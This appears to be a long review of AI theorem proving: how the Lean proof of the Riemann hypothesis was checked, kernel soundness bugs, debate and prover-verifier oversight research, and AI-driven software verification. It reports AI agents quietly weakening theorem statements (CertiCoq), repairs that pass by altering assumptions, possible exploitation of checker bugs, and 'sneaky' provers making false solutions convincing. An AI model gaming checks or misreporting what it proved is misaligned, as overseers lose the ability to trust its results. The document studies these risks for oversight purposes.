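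Twenty-five Fields medallists objected in September 2026 to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements will damage this process.

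Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he predicts that the objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that the standards for understanding and for valid proof have changed before, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret what AI produces, as they do with very long human proofs. Experts' study of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof supports his argument, but a single example doesn't show that mathematicians could keep up with hundreds of such proofs.

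The medallists' objection applies to prose as much as to Lean, since most of OpenAI's October manuscripts were in prose and were still hard to read. It is a reason to put more effort into explaining proofs, whichever language they are written in.

Lean gives an exact training signal, but a prose grader can be useful for training without being accurate enough to certify a theorem. *QED-Nano* (2026) chose a grader for a small prover by comparing how far each candidate scored a proof above or below the average for its problem. Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change these differences, so the grader would train the prover equally well. Prose graders can also reward work in fields whose definitions Mathlib lacks.

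Formal proofs can help train better graders for prose proofs. *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that relying on human labels limits how much training data developers can create. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets labels from Lean instead. It counts a prose proof as correct if the matching Lean code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the steps correspond. Its training set has 10,264 proofs with every step labeled. These labels are less certain than Lean's own verdict because the reviewing model can misjudge whether the prose matches the code.

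## Can a checked proof that nobody understands be trusted?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody yet understood all of it, not even Alpöge, who had not mastered some of the mathematics it uses.

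Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. The zeta function takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the primes follow their expected density about as closely as they could.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answer yes to the first three and no to the last.

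| Question | How people checked | Failure this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition | A proof of some other claim |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | Missing files and broken steps |
| Does it prove that statement? | `#print axioms`, comparator and con-leche | Hidden assumptions and altered definitions |
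| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Several independent proof checkers | A false proof that one checker accepts by mistake |

Mathlib's two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It writes the negative even integers as −2(n + 1) because n is a natural number and can be 0. Zeta has no ordinary value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so the definition excludes 1. The definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the theorem easier. The classification of finite simple groups lacked this safeguard because its statement needed thousands of lines of new definitions.

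Compiling a large proof takes some care. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox, isolated from his files, because AI-generated code could in theory delete them. The compilation then ran out of memory. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so the proof could not depend on a doctored library.

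Lean code can compile and still prove less than it appears to. It may rely on an extra axiom, which Lean's `#print axioms` command would reveal. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. They state that propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and that related elements become equal in the quotient by that relation.

A proof can also mislead by changing what its final line means, for example by giving a familiar name to a different function. Comparator, which Buzzard had also run on the Fermat proof, guards against this:

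1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this file imports only Mathlib.
2. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved theorem is the one in the challenge file.
4. It rejects any axiom missing from a permitted list, which the user supplies in a settings file like the example on Reservoir.
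5. It rechecks the exported proof with Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both.

The communities compared the statements with comparator and with a separate program, con-leche, and both found that the proved theorem was Mathlib's.

To rule out a kernel bug, they ran other checkers on the exported proof, which is 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times the size of Mathlib's. Sutherland's run of nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Another checker, lean4lean, checked the compiled files instead. It reached its step limit on five of them and accepted those once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions. A newer version of con-leche accepted it, and the communities' statement lists con-ron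 among the checkers they used.

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that the proof could be wrong only if all these checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This is almost right, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists some other assumptions: that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the challenge file states the intended theorem. Most of these assumptions are safer than usual here because there is a second comparison tool and the theorem's statement is short.

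### The bug of July 2026

If the kernel has no bugs and Lean's logic is consistent, every theorem the kernel accepts follows from the axioms. A single accepted proof of a contradiction would break this guarantee, because anything follows from a contradiction, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel processed nested inductive types. These are data types whose definitions use the type itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. While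 processing some of these definitions, the kernel failed to type-check one part. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

The disproof also passed nanoda. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but the version Kumar used lacked a different one. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean's. The disproof exploited both bugs, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda's. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. A second checker therefore gives little extra protection if it copies the first one's code or is out of date.

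These were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already noted earlier soundness bugs, which developers introduced when they extended the kernel for Lean 4, the current version of the language.

After the Collatz episode, some people worried that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug when a real proof was too hard. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical. He had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Breitner works on Lean's checkers, so he is likely to hear of such cases, but he may not see what happens in companies' training runs. A prover can also benefit from a bug without looking for one, as NanoProof did from its faulty connection to Lean. The Lean manual cautiously groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly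 malicious ones.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its soundness proof under his close supervision. In outline, the argument interprets every Lean type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

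The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a Rust program that uses a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that con-leche needs fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, so the extra assurance does not slow checking.

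The soundness proof has to assume that a set theory somewhat stronger than the usual one is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove any exist. They show that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in that form, so anyone who accepts the standard axioms and these cardinals has to accept the hypothesis if Lean's logic proves it.

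Claude was involved in the Riemann proof, in con-leche and in Sutherland's checks, which he ran with Anthropic's coding agent. That overlap would be a serious weakness if people had to trust Claude's output without checking it, but the official kernel has checked a proof that con-leche is sound, and other developers' checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland published the exported files, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

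### Should the kernel be smaller?

Lawrence Paulson responded to the Collatz episode by asking why so much is in Lean's kernel. In systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle, the trusted kernel has only a few principles, and developers derive recursive functions and data types from these outside the kernel. A mistake in a derivation may make it fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and Paulson notes that Rocq has also had soundness bugs there. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness.

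He also argued against storing proofs on the ground that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported in his postmortem that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the system found. This shows that a second checker can catch errors the kernel misses, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because these errors came from a deliberate search.

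De Moura's other argument is about security. Code that runs alongside a proof assistant might tamper with its memory, but a stored proof can be checked in a separate process where the proof author's code never runs. This is how con-leche could check the Riemann proof from a file of inert data.

Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner has built a tool that constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. Paulson wanted this kind of work done outside the kernel.

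### Truth without understanding

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm it "with full certainty". The point about certainty is correct, but it also applies to human proofs. Mathematicians relied for forty years on an unsound proof in the classification of finite simple groups. The Lean check is stronger evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true than refereeing normally provides.

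In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a reader can in principle follow one and see why the theorem holds, without trusting anyone. Someone who runs con-leche doesn't have to trust Anthropic, but she learns only that the theorem is true. The 17 million lines don't yet show her why, so they fall short if a proof must do that.

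People began looking for the reason at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reading project, had recorded the outcome of the checks by the end of the first day. It divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is an estimate that limits how large certain sums over primes can get. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, those sums would eventually exceed the limit. The function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2. The project took the estimate as an explicit hypothesis and had Lean check separately that the rest follows from it, so readers can concentrate on the estimate, knowing that the remainder is sound.

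### Finding an answer and checking one

AI developers face a similar problem when a system reasons better than the people who supervise it. They can still supervise it if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and con-leche checked the result in about three minutes.

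Researchers have used mathematics to study this gap because they can tell afterwards whether the supervisor was right. One approach is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps:

1. One debater states what the computer's memory contained halfway through.
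2. The other says whether the mistake comes before or after that point.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step.

Irving and colleagues proved that if debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. Without the debaters, the same judge could settle only questions with a short answer that is easy to check.

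Real debaters may not know where the mistake is. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with one wrong step that nobody can identify. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but any step she challenges has a 99% chance of being right. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the honest debater estimate how likely each step is to be right instead of locating the flaw. They proved that she can win with about as much computation as her opponent uses, provided that small errors in her estimates don't change the conclusion much. Long proofs generally don't meet this condition, because small risks of error add up over many steps.

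Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to guess where a mistake is. Debate is meant for questions where such a check is impossible.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, logic and coding. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also made them more accurate than working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. On the other tasks, including mathematics, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than working alone.

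Prover-verifier games train the stronger system to make its work easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school arithmetic problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for producing correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it played a "helpful" prover, and wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it played a "sneaky" one. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

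With training, the verifier became better at detecting wrong solutions. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training also made false solutions more convincing. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

These experiments used models that are now outdated, and school arithmetic is a poor test of supervising a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Formal proof makes harder tests possible, including on problems that no human could grade. Researchers could show a judge a research-level argument in prose, withhold the Lean result, and count how often the judge is fooled.

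### Where the analogy fails

Even perfect results on such tests would not necessarily carry over to the judgments AI developers most need. For example, an AI system might run 100 experiments and write a report concluding that a new model is safe to release. The table compares the position of the system's supervisors with that of the people who checked the Riemann proof.

| | Riemann proof | Safety report |
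|---|---|---|
| The claim | One precise statement, fixed in advance | "Safe" has no exact definition |
| The evidence | Complete, in one file | The system may have left out an experiment |
| The check | Covers every step | Reviewers examine a sample and use their judgment |
| A second opinion | Anyone can run another checker | Others must repeat the experiments |

Honesty is hard to check for the same reasons. A report can contain only true sentences and still mislead, and no kernel can detect that. Each step of a harmful plan may be harmless on its own. Research quality depends partly on whether the question was worth asking, and experts disagree about that.

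Systems may also improve fastest where checking is exact. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The proof alone is not enough to determine which of them is right. If Yudkowsky is, supervisors will have to judge very capable systems on questions they have no reliable way to test.

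Some lessons of the Riemann case apply even without a complete checker. Supervisors can fix the question and the measures of success before a system starts work, and keep both where the system can't change them, as with the challenge file. They can examine a record of the work in an environment the system doesn't control. They can use several reviewers with different origins, which are less likely to share a flaw; lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because they shared code. They can also have people and AI systems attack the checking process before relying on it, as Lean's developers did after July.

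Confidence in a checked proof does not transfer to a reviewed safety report. Very little room for error remains once independent checkers accept a Lean proof of a well-vetted statement. But independent reviewers who approve a safety report may all have missed the same omission, and a more capable system would be better at producing such omissions.

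## Can AI make formal verification of software cheap?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Because a program is a precise object, a proof can cover everything it might do, but somebody has to decide what it should do. The work has four parts: writing the specification, modelling the program and whatever it runs on, proving that the model meets the specification, and keeping the proof valid as the code changes. AI has made the third part, proving, much cheaper.

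### What seL4 cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. By 2009 its developers had proved it correct in Isabelle. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. The seL4 team divided up its effort roughly as follows.

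| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Prototype and executable model | 2.3 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools and general libraries | 9 |
| Proofs about seL4 itself | 11 |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including documentation. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the boot code and all the assembly code. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides, puts seL4's cost at $400 per line, compared with $100 for L4 Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, and $1,000 for Green Hills Integrity, a commercial high-security kernel.

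If proving is 70% of a project's cost, making it free leaves the other 30%, so the project gets at most 3.3 times cheaper. Making proving ten times cheaper leaves 37% of the cost. seL4's developers estimated that with their tools in place, a second kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, so free proofs would leave a quarter of the cost.

Proving and specifying are hard to separate in practice. During the first stage of the proof, the seL4 team made about 500 changes to the specification and the model, around half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or design. Some of the time recorded as proving therefore went into working out what the kernel should do. An AI prover can show that a specification is impossible to meet, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

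### How software proofs differ from mathematics

A theorem about a program depends on that program's own definitions, which can be numerous, whereas a theorem in mathematics often has a short statement that uses widely shared definitions. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in the programming language Rust. The tasks use Verus, a tool that lets programmers write specifications and proof hints alongside the code and passes the remaining reasoning to an automatic solver. The tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks. Those from one system, which manages clusters of computers, average 2,037 lines.

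Many of the proofs are long case analyses. seL4's proof, for example, has more than 150 invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". The proof must show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant. The individual arguments are seldom deep, but there are many of them, and they use lemmas that are useless outside the project.

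*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem from seL4 about swapping two capabilities, the tokens that let a program use a kernel object. The human proof has only three steps, but it uses a tactic and lemmas that few people outside such projects know. Existing language models failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a set of 500 Lean tasks from verification projects, reports that success fell most as the chains of project definitions behind a theorem got longer.

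### How well models do

Several groups have tested models on proofs from real projects. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for seL4. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Rocq. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested general agents in Lean.

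| Language | Theorems | Proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 660 from seL4 | 51.7% | Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Rocq | a sample from open-source projects | 90.3% | Zhou and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Lean | 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench | 93–100% | *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT*, October 2026 |
| Verus | 849 from eight systems | 94% | Yang and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.5 |

The low figure for Isabelle is probably due more to the prover than to the language. The prover has 7 billion parameters and writes each proof in one go. The previous best on seL4 was 27.1%, with GPT-4 and a different selection of theorems. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which adds error messages, counterexamples and Sledgehammer, reports a 94.4% success rate on 16 lemmas about a consensus protocol. But long proofs are still a problem for some provers. Zhou and colleagues cite a stepwise prover for seL4 that averaged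 77% but proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs had more than ten lines.

Feedback from the checker seems to matter as much in software verification as in mathematics. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), six open-weight models each proved between 0 and 12 of 100 Rocq theorems with one attempt per theorem.

The price per proof is already low. Opus 4.5 averaged $13.65 per task across all 849 Verus tasks, or about $11,600 in total. However, the model received the statements of the helper lemmas that human experts had used, and finding those is a large part of the job. On the 460 tasks with such lemmas, removing the statements lowered its success rate from 92% to 87% and raised the average cost to $52. On the cluster-management system, it proved only 41% of the tasks, at $96 per task.

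In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took a theorem from a verified project and removed its supporting proofs step by step. At the first level, one lemma lacks a proof, and at the last, the agent has only the program and its specification. With a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol reached the last level for 52 of 60 theorems. But it could reliably solve only 35% of levels overall, because the eight theorems it failed on were among those with the longest proofs and so had the most levels. The theorem with the longest proof rests on 655 lemmas, and GPT-6 Sol could prove it only when almost the entire human proof was still in place.

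The spending limit may explain some of these failures. But GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, got the same 35% without ever reaching the limit, so more money alone might not have been enough.

Agents can also write the program themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave them 90 minutes to write the code for a whole Lean project and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, completed 27 of 43 projects. It proved 87.3% of the specifications, but the ones it missed often depended on the same few invariants, which it had not found. A project with even a few unproved specifications isn't verified, because the code could have a bug that violates one of them.

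### Why a small change breaks many proofs

A change can break a proof without making the theorem false. Suppose someone changes the earlier definition of an even number from a = 2 * b to a = b + b. The sum of two even numbers is still even, but Lean rejects the last line of the proof, `rw [Nat.mul_add]`, because the goal no longer contains a multiplication. Replacing that line with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, fixes the proof. Other proofs that unpack the definition may need similar repairs, but proofs that only cite the theorem still work.

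Invariants further increase the proof work that a change requires. In a kernel with 150 invariants, a new operation requires 150 new arguments, one for each invariant, and a new invariant requires an argument for every existing operation. The amount of work therefore depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects.

| Change to seL4 | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing ones | less than a person-week |
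| A new scheduler design | 9 person-months |
| Single-use reply capabilities (under 5% of the code) | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

The scheduler figure comes from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014). The new design affected almost every place where the kernel uses the scheduler and required a new invariant that every thread in the queue is ready to run.

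### Repair by rule and by learning

Some repairs follow from the change itself. Talia Ringer and colleagues built PUMPKIN Pi for Rocq in 2021 to carry proofs from one type to an equivalent one. Two types are equivalent if there are functions in both directions that undo each other. For example, a number can be a chain of "add one" steps from zero or a string of binary digits. PUMPKIN Pi moves a proof from the first type to the second like this:

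1. The tool finds the equivalence, or the user supplies it.
2. It matches the parts of the old type with counterparts in the new one. "Zero" and "add one" become operations on binary numbers, and ordinary induction becomes a theorem about binary numbers that has the same two cases.
3. It goes through the old proof term and replaces each part with its counterpart.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the new term.
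5. The tool translates the term back into a suggested list of tactics, so that people can maintain it.

The new proof doesn't use the old type, so the developers can delete that type. But the method requires the old and new types to be equivalent, and most changes to software alter what the program does. If a data structure gets a new field, someone has to work out what should be true of that field.

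Learned repair handles such changes less predictably. A language model receives the new code, the old proof and the error message, proposes an edit, and tries again if the checker rejects it. The old proof is useful because its overall plan often still works. Baldur used error messages this way to repair its own failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues found two gaps in the messages that Rocq normally gives an agent. An error such as "found no matching subterm" doesn't show the goal, so RAIN reruns the proof up to the failing line and adds the goal and hypotheses to the message. Rocq also stops at the first error, so RAIN temporarily skips the failing branch and collects errors from later ones. On a sample of theorems, RAIN did about as well as Claude Code with the same kind of model at roughly half the cost. RAIN was repairing its own drafts, but an old proof broken by a code change would produce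 the same kinds of errors.

Mechanical fixes can repair many proofs that break when code changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested proofs after edits that reorganized a program. When part of a function moves into a new helper function, a proof that unfolds the original function must also unfold the helper. Adding the helper's name to the proof repaired 109 of the 139 failures where this fix could apply.

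Results on harder repairs are weaker. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) deleted proofs from multithreaded Rust programs. Agents filled 75–85% of the single gaps within 20 minutes, but completed only 29–47% of the modules that were missing all the selected proofs. Replacing a deleted proof is also easier than repairing one after the program changes, because with a deletion the code still matches its specification.

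Very little evidence comes from real version histories. *VeriPy* (2026) took changes from the histories of two Python web libraries, Django and Werkzeug, but had to reject both Django changes because the old code didn't meet the requirements. None of the four maintenance trials produced a proof within the three responses allowed. The sample is tiny, and the failures may be due as much to how the system handles Python as to the model. Lean's developers maintain one AI-written proof, for the checker con-leche, through real changes, but de Moura doesn't say how much work this takes.

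A project may also build again only because the repair agent made a change it wasn't permitted to make, for instance to a theorem's assumptions. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this "false success". To detect it, a separate program compares the files before and after the repair. The program can't judge whether a permitted change to a definition preserves its meaning, so a person has to review those changes.

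AI-written proofs may be harder to maintain than human ones. Silva and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol's proofs generally repeated more code than the originals. When an argument is repeated, one change can break every copy. This would matter less if repairs were cheap, but nobody has yet measured what they cost over years of development.

### What people still did in 2026

The best-documented project is a proof about CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. One stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove that this doesn't change what a program computes. The proof took about 96 hours and is about 7,800 lines of Rocq. Human experts had needed several months for a similar proof about another stage.

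Claude had that earlier proof as a template. When it started instead from an abandoned partial proof, it got stuck. Paraskevopoulou chose the strategy, corrected the main theorem statement, and fixed two lines by hand. She didn't record her hours, so we can't calculate how much human labour was saved.

The most worrying incident concerned programs that never stop. The standard argument requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original, but here it can take fewer. Claude quietly removed this requirement from the theorem, and Paraskevopoulou noticed only when she reached the top-level result. The finished proof covers only programs that stop.

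| Project | Result | Stated time | What the proof left to people or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq stage | 7,800 lines of Rocq | about 96 hours | Strategy, statements and review |
| RISC-V interpreter | 1,859 lines of Rocq | under 30 minutes | Interaction with the host computer |
| zlib compression | Round-trip theorem in Lean | not stated | Agreement with the original program |
| Security software in Ada/SPARK | A collection of verified programs | not stated | Errors in specifications |

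The interpreter from *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) runs 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. The same agent didn't finish in that time with Dafny, a verifier that relies on an automatic solver, perhaps because a solver timeout gives little indication of what to fix. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that the prover could not detect some defects in the Ada/SPARK programs. People found them with test data, trials against other software and review of the specifications.

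The zlib theorem shows how much can depend on the choice of specification. Lean's developers had Claude translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) calls this a sign that AI can convert production software to a verified form. But a compressor and decompressor that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib comes from the library's ordinary tests.

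### Will cheaper proofs be enough?

Kleppmann predicts that formal verification will become mainstream. He expects AI to make proofs vastly cheaper, and he thinks AI-written code makes them more necessary because people can't review it all. He accepts that the hard part will become writing the specification, but says this is much quicker than writing the proof.

De Moura adds that specifications can be made easier to write by using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. An engineer might write the simplest possible sorting program, for example, and have AI write an efficient version and prove that both always give the same output. This works well for compression, cryptography and data structures. It helps less with a medical device or a voting system, where people may disagree about what the simple version should do.

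Sceptics reply that specifications can be wrong or incomplete. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, but their agents still exposed several errors, for instance by proving that no program could satisfy a specification. Such a proof can't reveal a specification that is satisfiable but too weak. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify, and the proofs were valid because the specifications didn't require speed.

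seL4 had a gap of the same kind. Its proof established what the kernel does, not how long it takes. When Klein and colleagues later analysed its timing, they found that an urgent signal might have to wait about a second, far too long for a device such as a medical implant. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, according to Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues in *seL4*. Developers can extend a model to cover more of this, but each extension is more modelling work, which cheap proofs don't remove.

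The optimists have the stronger case about proving. For components with a clear specification and few outside dependencies, the remaining cost of verification may already be low enough to justify it. But Kleppmann acknowledges that demand also depends on who bears the harm from bugs, and much of it falls on users. Suppose a program's bugs will cause $1 million of harm, $200,000 of it to the developer. If free proofs cut the cost of verification from $2 million to $600,000, verifying the program becomes worthwhile for society, but the developer would still lose $400,000.

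## Does advancing AI theorem proving make AI safer?

Proving an AI system safe requires more than a good theorem prover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

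Suppose an AI controls a water heater and reads the temperature once a minute. It turns the heater on at 45 degrees or below and off above 45.

| Part | In the example | Can a theorem prover supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The water warms by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on, and cools with it off | No, someone has to study the heater |
| Safety specification | The water never exceeds 50 degrees | No, people have to choose the limit |
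| Verifier | A proof that water starting at 45 degrees or below never exceeds 48 | Yes |

The proof is that a minute of heating from 45 degrees or below takes the water to 48 at most, and above 45 the water cools. But if a fault makes the heater add 6 degrees a minute, the water can reach 51. The proof is still valid, because it only covers heaters that add at most 3 degrees a minute.

Theorem provers help with the third part. Dalrymple and colleagues expected machine learning to make such proofs much easier to find, and they cited HyperTree Proof Search, Baldur and AlphaGeometry as signs of progress. If a full proof is not achievable, they would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

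Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems*. Developers would turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary programs that come with proofs, and build hardware that cannot run anything else. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. AI has since made proving much easier, but they wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification.

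### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified that the landing software would not fail because of certain internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

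Biology is even harder. Dickson thinks that proving a virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so even "never misinform" has no obvious formal version.

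In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He also objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem into the world model, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

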